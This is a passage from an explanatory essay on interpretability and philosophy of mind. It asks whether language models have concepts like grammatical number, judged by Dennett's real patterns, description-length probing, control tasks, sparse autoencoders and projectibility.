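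Someone can describe the activations of Schiffman's models without mentioning grammar, as two clusters along one axis, but then needs one bit per opening to specify its cluster. Attributing PLURAL to the models saves almost all of that bit if the clusters closely match the subject's number, because the receiver can see from the opening whether the subject is plural.

The activation-based version should require a saving in each kind of data, not just in the total. At 16 bits each, pythia-1b's activations for five tokens of text take 2.6 million bits, while the choice of verb takes one bit. If only the total counted, any property reflected in the activations could pass the test without affecting the output.

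The network's weights also raise the difficulty that Conway's rule raised for gliders, because anyone who has the weights and the text can recompute every activation exactly without mentioning plurals. Pythia-1b has roughly a billion weights, which take 16 billion bits to store. Once the record covers about 6,100 five-token texts, the weights take fewer bits than a list of the activations, and no concept can improve on a description that is already complete.

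One way around this problem is to compare descriptions of coarser data, such as which verb the model prefers. Recording exceptions to the rule about plurals takes about 0.29 bits per opening, so the rule and its exceptions would be a shorter description than the weights until the record covered some 56 billion openings. Using the rule also requires checking only the subject, whereas using the weights requires running the whole network for every prediction.

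The two versions can give different results. A model might choose its verbs correctly even if nobody can find a clear trace of number in its activations. It would then have the concept PLURAL on the behavior-only version, but nobody could show that it had the concept on the activation-based one. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Sean Goedecke worries instead about the opposite mismatch, in which a probe finds a property that the model's behavior doesn't reflect.

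Goedecke's blog post imagines a toy language model that can't answer questions about what one person thinks another person knows. A probe as large as GPT-4 might still find a reliable pattern for such beliefs about beliefs in the toy model's activations, because the activations carry information about the words in the question and the probe can compute the rest. Similarly, one could claim that a long row of zeros contains the prime numbers because one can pick out the second, third, fifth and seventh zeros and so on, but all the information about primes is in the instructions for picking. The toy model fails the activation-based version of Dennett's test because attributing the concept to it doesn't predict its answers. The description would also have to include the probe, which is far larger than the model.

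Goedecke also applies Dennett's scale of realism to concepts that researchers find with probes. A follower of Fodor could hold that each concept has its own counterpart in the model's weights. A follower of Davidson or Dennett could hold that concepts have no such counterparts but are real enough because they help people predict and control the model. A follower of Rorty would reject the question of whether the concepts are real, and a follower of Churchland would expect better research to replace them. Goedecke doesn't choose among these positions, though he takes Churchland's more seriously for networks than for people because the study of networks is so young.

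Goedecke concludes that a pattern of activations exists only insofar as it is a useful predictive tool. In a footnote, he offers realists a weaker claim, that usefulness is our only reason for confidence that the pattern tracks something real. Only the first claim is deflationary. Fodor could accept the second because it concerns the evidence for concepts and leaves open what they are. Under either claim, Goedecke trusts a pattern only if boosting or reducing it changes what the model does. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, demonstrated such a change in May 2024 by boosting a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, after which Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

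### Grammar as a real pattern

The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2025) apply Dennett's idea to grammar in their *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* article, *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*. They argue that linguistic structure is a real pattern because it gives a compressed, useful representation of important aspects of language.

Futrell and Mahowald expect a network's handling of agreement to come from a messy mixture of processes that correspond only roughly to notions like "grammatical subject". They argue that linguists should still keep such notions rather than study only the mixture, and they use Dennett's example of aliens who can predict everything people do from atomic physics. The aliens know that a certain clump of atoms will move towards the coffee shop, but not that the person wants coffee. Their theory is accurate, but it is extremely cumbersome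 and misses what this trip has in common with other trips for coffee. A theory of agreement that described every circuit but never mentioned subjects would have the same faults.

They also use the idea to explain why language models work at all. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards compressed representations of that text, so if grammatical structure helps to compress language, a good model will probably pick it up. In an example they borrow from Stephen Wolfram, the fraction 3227/555 is 5.8144144144..., with 144 repeating forever, so one can tell that its millionth decimal is a 4 without dividing that far. The compression argument is a reason to look for PLURAL in a trained network, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it, since a network might compress text in ways that don't match linguists' categories.

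Futrell and Mahowald imagine researchers finding one unit in a network whose value is positive if and only if the first of two words c-commands the second. C-command is a relation between positions in the trees that linguists draw for sentences. Such a find would be strong evidence that the relation is useful for predicting English. Finding nothing would be much harder to interpret, because the researchers might have used the wrong method, networks might do without c-command, or people might do without it too. Futrell and Mahowald don't expect any real result to be so clean, and they deny that linguistic structure needs an internal mechanism to be real, which puts them close to the behavior-only version.

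Their claim is mainly about language, however, and applying it to a particular model takes a further step. English agreement can be a real pattern in a library of novels without the library having any concepts. To attribute SUBJECT to pythia-1b, one needs a record of what pythia-1b does, including on sentences that no novelist has written.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to their critics, including Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman, who objected that the Game of Life works the other way round, with a simple rule underneath and complicated patterns on top. They answer that beliefs are a better comparison. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to that belief, yet attributing it to them helps predict what they will say. Futrell and Mahowald conclude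 that a pattern can be "genuinely explanatory, not just a convenient fiction" without matching any single mechanism. Raphaël Millière, who is sympathetic, thinks they underrate what the study of mechanisms could show.

### Useful to whom?

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues take a more permissive view in *Large Language Models* (2023). They point out that we cannot see other people's mental states either. When a man runs towards a bus stop, we say he wants to catch the bus because this makes sense of what he is doing and lets us predict that he will wave at the driver. Users can do the same with a language model, for example by saying that it has confused two things and rephrasing the request accordingly. For landing a rover on Mars, a physical model works better. According to van Dijk and colleagues, whether we should attribute understanding to a system depends on how much this helps us,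 not on whether the system actually has understanding.

Van Dijk and colleagues move away from Dennett towards Rorty by counting more kinds of usefulness. Dennett thought a pattern was in the data whether or not anyone profited from it, and his definition counts only help with description and prediction. Their examples include chatbots that imitate dead relatives, which might console the bereaved, although they stress that they aren't recommending such uses. Consolation could justify talking to a chatbot as if it remembered one's grandmother, but it doesn't shorten any description of the chatbot.

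Van Dijk and colleagues also allow the answer to vary between communities. Scientists want a theory to be simple, cover a wide field and fit with other accepted theories, so they may have good reason to reject an attribution that suits everyday users. On the real-patterns account, the two groups can use different descriptions, as Jones and Brown did with the dots, but neither can make a pattern real by finding it convenient. Van Dijk and colleagues do not object to looking for activations that accompany particular attributions, but they treat this as a separate level of explanation.

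### Interpretationism with and without "quasi"

Interpretationism, or interpretivism, is the view that having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it. On this view, belief depends on patterns in the system's behavior as a whole and requires neither a particular internal state nor consciousness. Smith and colleagues take this view, granting that an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief but denying that a belief needs one.

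In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that it is raining if its behavior can be interpreted, by an appropriate scheme, as that of a system that believes it is raining. Interpretationists offer the same definition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that Chalmers readily admits this. The new term lets people discuss whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, which affects the commands it will use, without first settling whether models have beliefs.

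One could define quasi-concepts in the same way, so that a model has quasi-PLURAL if it passes the real-patterns test. Nearly everyone could accept this, including people who think language models have no concepts. The real-patterns account is the controversial claim that passing the test is all there is to having a concept, so the prefix "quasi-" adds nothing.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) investigate both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act, and they check the representations against several philosophical theories of representation. On an approach like theirs, a good pattern in behavior settles only part of the question of whether a model has concepts.

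Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, defends a different kind of deflationary account. She is a realist about the vehicles of representation but deflationary about their content. A theory of vision might specify exactly which mathematical function some cells compute from the light that reaches the eye. For Egan, saying that the cells represent edges is a useful gloss that connects the mathematics to what we wanted to explain, which is how people see objects. Which gloss is appropriate depends partly on the interests of the people giving the explanation.

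On Egan's account, the direction for PLURAL in the activations and the computation along it would be real, but the label "plural" would be a gloss for people interested in grammar. Dennett's account doesn't need a vehicle such as this direction, since a pattern in behavior may be enough. But on his account the label can't be only a gloss, because "are if the subject is plural" is the part of the 622-bit description that makes the predictions.

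### Three unset quantities

Applying the definition to an actual network requires settling three things it leaves open. One is decodability, which is how well a probe can read a property off the activations and how much computation it needs to do so. A single weighted sum needs very little and Goedecke's giant probe needs an absurd amount, but many probes fall in between. The definition doesn't specify how elaborate a probe may be before the concept should be attributed to the probe instead of the network.

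Generalization depends on the range of cases considered. A model might pass on openings like "The keys to the cabinet" and fail on "The scissors in the drawer", on questions, or on sentences with four nouns between the subject and the verb. It would then have PLURAL only over the narrow range. Someone who can choose the range after seeing the results can usually find one that supports attributing the concept to the model.

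The word "shorter" covers a saving of one bit as well as a million. It also doesn't specify whether attributing a concept of grammatical number to a network need only help predict one choice between "is" and "are", or must also help predict "these", "they" and everything else that depends on number.

Changing one of these quantities often changes the others. In pythia-1b, a direction for plurality consists of 2,048 weights, which take 32,768 bits at 16 bits each, nearly a hundred times as many as the rule about plurals takes. With 1,000 openings, stating the direction takes far more bits than it could save in predicting verbs. With a few hundred thousand openings, it could save more bits than it takes to state, but only if it still separates singular from plural in all of them.

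## How easily must a concept be readable from the activations?

Suppose a probe labels the subjects of new sentences as singular or plural and gets 95% of them right. The network's activations may separate singular from plural so neatly that a weighted sum of them is enough to give the label. Or the activations may only preserve the words of the sentence, and the probe may have learned enough English grammar in training to work out the label from the words. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but the real-patterns account has to distinguish them, because the probe counts as part of the description.

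### The sentence is still in there

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of all subjects are plural, someone who knows nothing about a sentence is one bit short of knowing its subject's number. In symbols, with *T* for the label and *R* for the activations,

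I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*),

where H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label at the start and H(*T* | *R*) is what remains for someone who knows the activations.

Nobody can calculate H(*T* | *R*) directly, but every probe gives an upper bound on it, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complicated, although the usual advice at the time was to keep probes simple.

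Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that their next step casts doubt on the whole exercise. The data-processing inequality, a theorem, implies that a calculation can't add information that its input didn't contain. A network calculates its activations from the sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about the subject's number than the sentence does. They can't contain less either if no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, because one could then work back from the activations to the sentence. Activations consist of thousands of numbers, so an exact match is so unlikely that Pimentel and colleagues ignore it. The activations therefore contain just as much information about grammatical number as the printed sentence, whether the network is trained or has random weights.

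Mutual information doesn't measure how much work it takes to extract the information. By that standard, an unassembled jigsaw puzzle contains as much information about the picture as the finished puzzle.

The difficulty of extracting information matters in practice. The same researchers trained elaborate probes on BERT in eleven languages and compared its activations with fastText, which assigns each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as the word alone. But when the task was to label parts of speech, the probes recovered more information from BERT than from fastText in only five languages. In the other six they recovered slightly less, because a probe with limited training data can't find all the information. On a harder task, labeling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's advantage was at most 12%.

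Pimentel and colleagues recommended that researchers study "ease of extraction" instead, though they didn't define it. They warned that counting a probe's layers wouldn't be an adequate measure, since a probe with one large enough hidden layer can approximate practically any function.

### A probe that learns nonsense

One way to test how much a probe learns by itself is to train it on labels that the network can't have learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. Their probes had to assign each word in a newspaper text one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random but fixed part of speech, so that "keys" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. The labels have nothing to do with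 grammar, so the probe can only succeed by memorizing them word by word.

Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums only | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

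The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on nonsense labels. In the task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this type did better on the nonsense labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%). Dropout, a popular way of restraining probes by randomly switching off some units during training, didn't reliably help.

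The same check would work for PLURAL. Researchers could randomly label each of the 200 noun forms in the thousand openings "heads" or "tails". A probe that learns these labels has in effect stored a 200-bit list of the kind the plural rule was supposed to replace.

Control tasks have become standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, has a section on them, and some researchers now report selectivity instead of accuracy. To design a control, researchers have to guess what else the probe might be relying on. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well just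 by telling early from late. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments still outperformed their counterparts with shuffled labels.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity penalizes memorization, although much of knowing a language is memorization. An English speaker has to memorize that the plural of "mouse" is "mice". They also pointed out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so the task is an odd baseline for grammar.

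*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found another problem with selectivity. Its method, which replaces the separate classifier with prompts to the language model, got 74.48% of random labels right, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. Judged by that gap, its selectivity, the method would be the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations can carry information about random labels, which selectivity assumes they can't. Each label depends only on the word, and the activations identify the word.

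### Paying for the probe in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluated probes by a number of bits instead of by accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of sentences, but only Alice has the correct label for each. She has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

She can use a probe to do it, because a label that the probe predicts confidently and correctly needs very few bits to send. If the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.95, sending it takes −log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.07 bits. If the probe gives it 0.05, sending it takes 4.3 bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice has to get that to him too.

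One solution, the variational code, is to send the probe's weights, each only as precisely as the task requires. The other, the online code, avoids sending the weights. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any compression. Then she and Bob each train the same probe in the same way on that block, and she uses it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, compress the following block with the improved probe, and go on like this until Bob has all the labels. The total is

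L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one. The sum covers every block after the first.

In an invented example, two probes learn to classify 1,600 sentences as singular or plural. Probe A reads one layer of a network and probe B reads another. After training on all 1,600 sentences, each classifies 95% of new sentences correctly. The table assumes that a probe's confidence always matches its accuracy, so a probe with 90% accuracy needs H(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits per label.

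| Labels sent | Accuracy of A | Bits with A | Accuracy of B | Bits with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe yet | 100 | no probe yet | 100 |
| 101–200 | 90% | 47 | 60% | 97 |
| 201–400 | 95% | 57 | 70% | 176 |
| 401–800 | 95% | 115 | 80% | 289 |
| 801–1,600 | 95% | 229 | 90% | 375 |
| Total | | 548 | | 1,037 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits, so probe A saves 1,052 bits and probe B saves 563. Probe B needs many more examples to do as well as probe A, which suggests that the concept of number is harder to find in probe B's layer.

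Writing out a direction for plurality takes far more bits than it could save on a short record. The online code also avoids this problem, because Bob works out the direction from the labels he has and the activations he already holds. The only overhead is the extra bits Alice sends while the probe is still bad, and she sends few of them if grammatical number is easy to read.

This is close to Dennett's measure. Alice's bit map corresponds to the list of labels, her rule to the probe, and her exceptions to the bits needed when the probe is wrong or unsure. Dennett's bets also have a counterpart. Someone who bet on each label at even odds, staking a share of their money set by the probe's confidence, would double their money 1,052 times with probe A and 563 times with probe B.

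Dennett's test, applied to a network, is whether the concept shortens a description of the activations and the behavior, while Voita and Titov test whether the activations shorten a description of the concept's labels. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so with perfect codes both would save the same number of bits. The rules would still differ in complexity, since it may be easy to get from the activations to "plural" and hard to get from "plural" to the activations. A short code for the labels is therefore good evidence that PLURAL is a real pattern in the activations, but it isn't enough to pass Dennett's full test.

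The code length worked on real data as its inventors had hoped. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with about 950,000 words and a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
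| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate for random labels than for real parts of speech in eight of the ten settings Voita and Titov tried, but the code for the real labels was shorter in all ten. The variational code gave similar lengths and also trimmed the probe. On the model's first layer, the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each and shrank to 55 and 35 for the real labels, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

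Selectivity and code length can rank layers differently. Hewitt and Liang found their weighted-sum probe more selective on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on its first (26.0), although it was slightly less accurate there. Voita and Titov's code for the real labels is shorter on the first layer. Selectivity is higher on the second layer partly because individual words are harder to identify there. Code length is the better guide here because the real-patterns account depends on how short the description using the concept is, regardless of how badly random labels could be described from the same layer.

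### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights can choose correctly between "is" and "are" only by luck, so it shouldn't count as having the concept PLURAL under any sensible standard. Untrained networks are therefore a useful test of the standards.

Voita and Titov took ELMo, kept its trained word embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. A probe on the first layer still labeled 95.7% of parts of speech correctly, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. The difference was larger in online code length, which was 294 kilobits for the random network and 192 for the trained one. The word embeddings alone needed 462 kilobits, so by this measure the random layers gave well over half of the savings that the trained layers did. Random layers help because they mix information from neighboring words into each word's activations, which is often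 what a probe needs to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb.

Code length can also mislead. In one of the seven tasks, deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code for the second layer was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8 kilobits), although the online code was shorter for the trained one.

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they produce tens of thousands of features that nobody chose in advance. Researchers usually have another language model explain each feature from examples of text where it is active, then test whether a model can use the explanation to pick out the words that activate the feature in other examples. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders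 to trained models from the Pythia family and to copies with random weights. In the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise, so the method does not give high scores to every set of features.

Features in the random networks appear to track mostly the words themselves. Heap and colleagues looked at how many different tokens activated each feature. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network passes the identity of "keys" along more or less intact, so the autoencoder finds a feature for "keys", and the explanation "the word keys" is correct. A feature for plural nouns would also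 have to be active for "lanterns" and "mice".

By Dennett's criterion, the feature for "keys" in a random network is a real pattern, since it helps to describe the activations and predict new ones, but the network didn't learn it. The test excludes this feature if it requires a feature to save bits in describing the network's behavior as well as its activations, because knowing that the input contains "keys" doesn't help to predict anything useful about a random network's output. Researchers could also count only the bits a feature saves beyond those saved in an untrained copy of the same network.

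In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used activations from the trained models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but fixed part of each autoencoder at random values or let it change only slightly from them. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for matching single features to known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's knowledge.

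In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created synthetic activations, each a list of 100 numbers made by combining a few of 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions captured 71% of the variation in the activations. So a description can compress data quite well while getting most of the underlying parts wrong. This is a problem for a realist about features. It is less of a problem for someone who follows Dennett, but they still have to explain why nearly random dictionaries do almost as well, because that result raises the question of which dictionary's features to attribute to the network.

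### Rocks and walls

Researchers also try to match a network to a whole algorithm by looking for a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The match counts as good if changing the activations that stand for a variable has the same effect on the output as changing the variable itself. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions every neural network matches every algorithm. They also took language models with random weights, which couldn't work out who receives the drink in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and found mappings under which the models perfectly matched an algorithm for doing so.

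Philosophers had met this problem long before, with simpler objects than networks. In the 1980s Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock carries out every simple computation. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, since its temperature and surroundings keep changing. Suppose a machine alternates between states X and Y. We can call the rock's condition in the first minute X, in the second Y, in the third X again, and so on, and the rock then goes through the same states as the machine. John Searle made the same point about the wall behind him, which he thought must contain some pattern of moving molecules that matches the word processor WordStar. Putnam and Searle concluded that computation can't be what makes something a mind, since on this understanding every object carries out every computation.

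Chalmers replied that Putnam's rock only matches what the machine happens to do. A real implementation must also match what the machine would have done from other starting points and with other inputs. He also required a separate part of the physical system to correspond to each part of the computation's states, since the states of any interesting computation have several parts. The first requirement doesn't rule out the mappings of Sutter and colleagues, which pass tests in which researchers change the activations. The second might, because an unrestricted mapping can mix all of a layer's activations together before it picks anything out. But networks routinely spread a property over many activations, as with the direction for plurality, so a strict version of the second requirement would also rule out the matches that researchers want to keep.

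Millhouse accepts that a system must behave correctly under changes, and also requires the interpretation to be simple. This helps with the rock. Reading a thousand successive states of a rock as the correct answers to a thousand questions about singular and plural requires a table with an entry for every state. The table has no entry for state 1,001, and it takes a thousand bits, the same as the list of answers, so the interpretation saves nothing on Dennett's measure.

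Goedecke gives a similar example about his own brain. He can't read German well enough to recognize verbs, but a mind-reader who knows German could still find a pattern in his brain that occurs whenever he sees a German verb, by combining his brain's responses to all the letter combinations that make up German verbs. Unlike the rock, his brain does respond to the letters, so the mind-reader's rule would work for new sentences too. But the rule would have to include something like a German dictionary, which should count toward the rule's complexity.

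Sutter and colleagues concluded that, without a restriction such as linearity, there is no principled way to weigh a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Description length does provide a way to weigh them, since it measures both the mapping and its errors in bits. But the weighting still depends on an agreed language, which for Voita and Titov's codes means the kind of probe Alice and Bob agree to train.

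### Why weighted sums?

In practice, most researchers allow only weighted sums of the activations. Sometimes this is a precaution. Lee and colleagues give the example of a 2019 study in which Hewitt and Christopher Manning recovered the distances between words in grammatical trees from a network's activations. Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe so that the probe itself wouldn't learn to parse sentences. Since then, many researchers have cited the linear representation hypothesis to justify linear tools, often without testing it on the model and property they were studying.

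A better reason is that each attention head, and the sub-network in each layer, starts by taking weighted sums of the activations. The final comparison with the vocabulary is also a set of weighted sums. If a weighted sum can separate singular from plural, any later component can do the same in its first step. A linear probe therefore measures how easily the rest of the network could access the property, but not whether it does. For example, in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed the features behind a probe for toxic language. The probe's score dropped, but the model's next token stayed the same.

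Some evidence also suggests that the directions found by linear probes matter to training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied two Pythia models at 19 points during training. They trained linear probes for twelve properties, such as parts of speech, and measured how strongly next-token prediction error depended on the probes' directions. They compared this with random directions and with probes trained on nonsense labels. In pythia-1b, from the 64th training step onward, the error depended more strongly on the directions for the real property than on those for nonsense labels in about 90% of the measurements.

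Linearity is not a sharp boundary. A layer's sub-network applies a non-linear function to each of its weighted sums and then adds up the results, so a later component can also read arrangements that no single weighted sum can. Lee and colleagues report that language models know both the capitals of countries and the names of companies' chief executives. A linear formula could predict the activations for a capital from those for its country, but this failed for companies and their chief executives. A later study linked the difference to how often the two names appear together in the training text. If linear readability were the standard, a model could know who runs which company and still lack the concept CHIEF EXECUTIVE, because the names didn't appear together often enough in its training text.

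The clearest example is a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to distinguish white stones from black ones were right only 62–75% of the time. When researchers instead trained linear probes to distinguish the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's, the probes in the fourth of seven layers were right 99% of the time.

A strict linear standard is too harsh. It implies that this network has the concept MY STONE but lacks WHITE STONE, yet anyone who knows which stones belong to the player and whose turn it is also knows which stones are white. Description length gives a more sensible result. Both concepts help to describe the activations, but the description that uses MY STONE is shorter because the one that uses WHITE STONE needs an extra clause about whose turn it is. The first probes failed, which was useful because it showed that researchers were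 looking for the wrong concept. A more powerful probe might have hidden this by working out the colors itself.

Theory doesn't yet explain why weighted sums work in the layers where they do. According to Lee and colleagues, the mathematical arguments for linear representations apply only to a network's last layer, while most experiments find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. They propose a stricter definition, under which a property is linearly represented if some linear formula predicts it with an average error no greater than a set tolerance. The researcher still has to choose that tolerance.

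Linearity thus looks like a convenient approximation to a more principled limit on the total number of bits needed to describe how to read the concept. For a network, a natural candidate for the description language is the set of operations that its own layers perform. A weighted sum would have the shortest description, a weighted sum followed by one non-linear step would have a somewhat longer one, and a probe the size of GPT-4 would take far more bits to describe than it could save. This would answer some of the worry about arbitrary languages, but it wouldn't settle how many bits a probe has to save. Probe A and probe B both save bits, so by Dennett's criterion PLURAL is a real pattern in both layers.

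## How far must the pattern hold in new cases?

A concept can save many bits on the sentences researchers have already collected and still mislead them about the next one. For the thousand openings like "The keys to the cabinet", the rule "are if the subject is plural, otherwise is" took 336 bits, and the rule and its exceptions together took 622. Suppose all hundred nouns have regular plurals and no singular form ends in *s*. Then "are if the subject ends in s, otherwise is" fits the record equally well. The two rules have the same number of characters, so the second description also takes 622 bits. Researchers can't tell from the thousand openings whether the concept is PLURAL or ENDS IN S. They would need openings for which the two rules predict different verbs, such as "The children by the gate" or "The bus by the gate".

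If researchers choose a code in advance, the probability that it encodes random data in at least *k* fewer bits than the bit map is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. A saving of 378 bits is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that the record contains some regularity, but it doesn't show which regularity will continue.

A pattern can compress existing data without holding in any new cases. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes out the results twice. The 2,000 symbols fit into little more than 1,000 bits because the first half perfectly predicts the second, but the list doesn't help predict the next toss.

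### Ladyman and Ross's two conditions

James Ladyman and Don Ross amended Dennett's criterion in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), which uses real patterns to give an account of what exists in all the sciences. They kept the idea that a pattern simplifies the data, and added that it must be projectible and not redundant.

As Suñé and Martínez explain the first condition, one thing projects another if you can calculate the second from the first. Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be next year from the present positions and speeds of the bodies around it. A pattern is projectible if it makes such calculations possible for many inputs that nobody has observed. Ladyman and Ross require many inputs because they want to exclude a machine that stores one answer to one question.

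Suñé and Martínez doubt that this is enough, because someone could join many questions into one long question and store one long answer. They therefore require the machine that does the calculation to be very small, so that any stored table must count as part of the pattern.

The second condition admits only patterns needed to reconstruct the data completely. It would exclude the concept PLURAL NOUN PRINTED IN BLACK, which predicts a model's verbs exactly as well as PLURAL does but takes longer to state because it mentions color.

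Suñé and Martínez found that Ladyman and Ross's definition fails to exclude such cases. In their example, the data consist of a random 600-megabyte string, written twice. The first 200 megabytes of that string are a pattern worth knowing about, because they occur twice. Now add 200 megabytes of junk to them. The padded pattern still passes, because Ladyman and Ross reject a pattern only if a simpler one reconstructs *all* the data, and no pattern that short can do so. Suñé and Martínez propose comparing patterns directly. Pattern Q is dispensable for data D if there is a simpler pattern P such that

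K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P),

where K(D | P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when it has P to work with. In words, Q adds nothing to what P already provides. This excludes the padded pattern and the black print.

Suñé and Martínez's definition doesn't exclude the coin tosses. They grant that it counts any random string as real, because one can always construct data that contain the string twice. Their definition therefore fixes the second condition but no longer requires the first, projectibility, which matters more for attributing concepts to networks. Ladyman still requires it in *Patterns All The Way Up*, where he writes that "there are no real things without projectibility". He counts predictions about what would happen if things were different as part of projectibility. For instance, Newton's law of gravitation implies that the Earth's orbit would be less stable without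 the Moon.

### Where do the patterns of language reside?

Ryan Nefdt brought this theory to linguistics. In *Language, Science, and Structure*, he describes languages as real patterns that emerge from complex biological systems, namely communities of speakers. In *Real patterns and the structure of language* (2023), he asks whether language models uncover the hidden structure of language or only pick up associations that help with prediction. Projectibility makes this question easier to test, because a model that has only picked up associations between words should go wrong where its training text contains no similar examples.

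Stanton (2025) objected that Nefdt's analysis doesn't separate languages from other things with compressible patterns, such as birdsong. Nefdt replies in *Patterns and Linguistic Reality* (2026) that the linguistic community helps determine which patterns are real. If so, the new cases that test a model's concept PLURAL should be ones that English speakers would treat as plural, whatever else the model's activations group together.

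In a 2026 commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article about grammar as a real pattern, Nefdt and Ladyman ask whether the patterns are in what speakers produce or in their minds. The answer affects which new cases matter. More text can test patterns in what speakers produce, but testing patterns in the mind also requires looking at how people understand sentences and where they make mistakes. Nefdt and Ladyman doubt that success with text settles whether the patterns are in the mind, because engineers built language models to predict the next token, not to explain cognition. They also allow that formal grammar and language models might each capture different aspects of language, just as climate scientists use several incompatible models for different purposes.

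In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald treat linguistic theory as an account of observable linguistic behavior, whatever mechanism produces that behavior. They concede that models sometimes analyze sentences wrongly and that the models' representations don't always generalize the way people's do.

One of their examples shows how much can depend on the choice of new cases. To turn "The key is old" into a question, you can move either the first "is" or the main verb to the front. Both rules give "Is the key old?" But for "The key that is on the table is old", the first rule gives the ungrammatical "Is the key that on the table is old?" In a 2018 study, recurrent networks learned a rule like the first, based on word order. In a 2025 study that used the same training data but a different training objective, the networks learned the second rule, which is based on sentence structure.

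The reply leaves Nefdt and Ladyman's question partly open for human languages. The question is easier for a claim about a single network, because the relevant data are that network's activations and output. Researchers still have to decide which new inputs to try.

### Changing the instruction

The mildest test uses new inputs of the same kind, such as more sentence openings with different nouns. A harder test changes the topic or the format, for example by asking a question instead of starting a sentence. The hardest test changes only what the concept is supposed to track.

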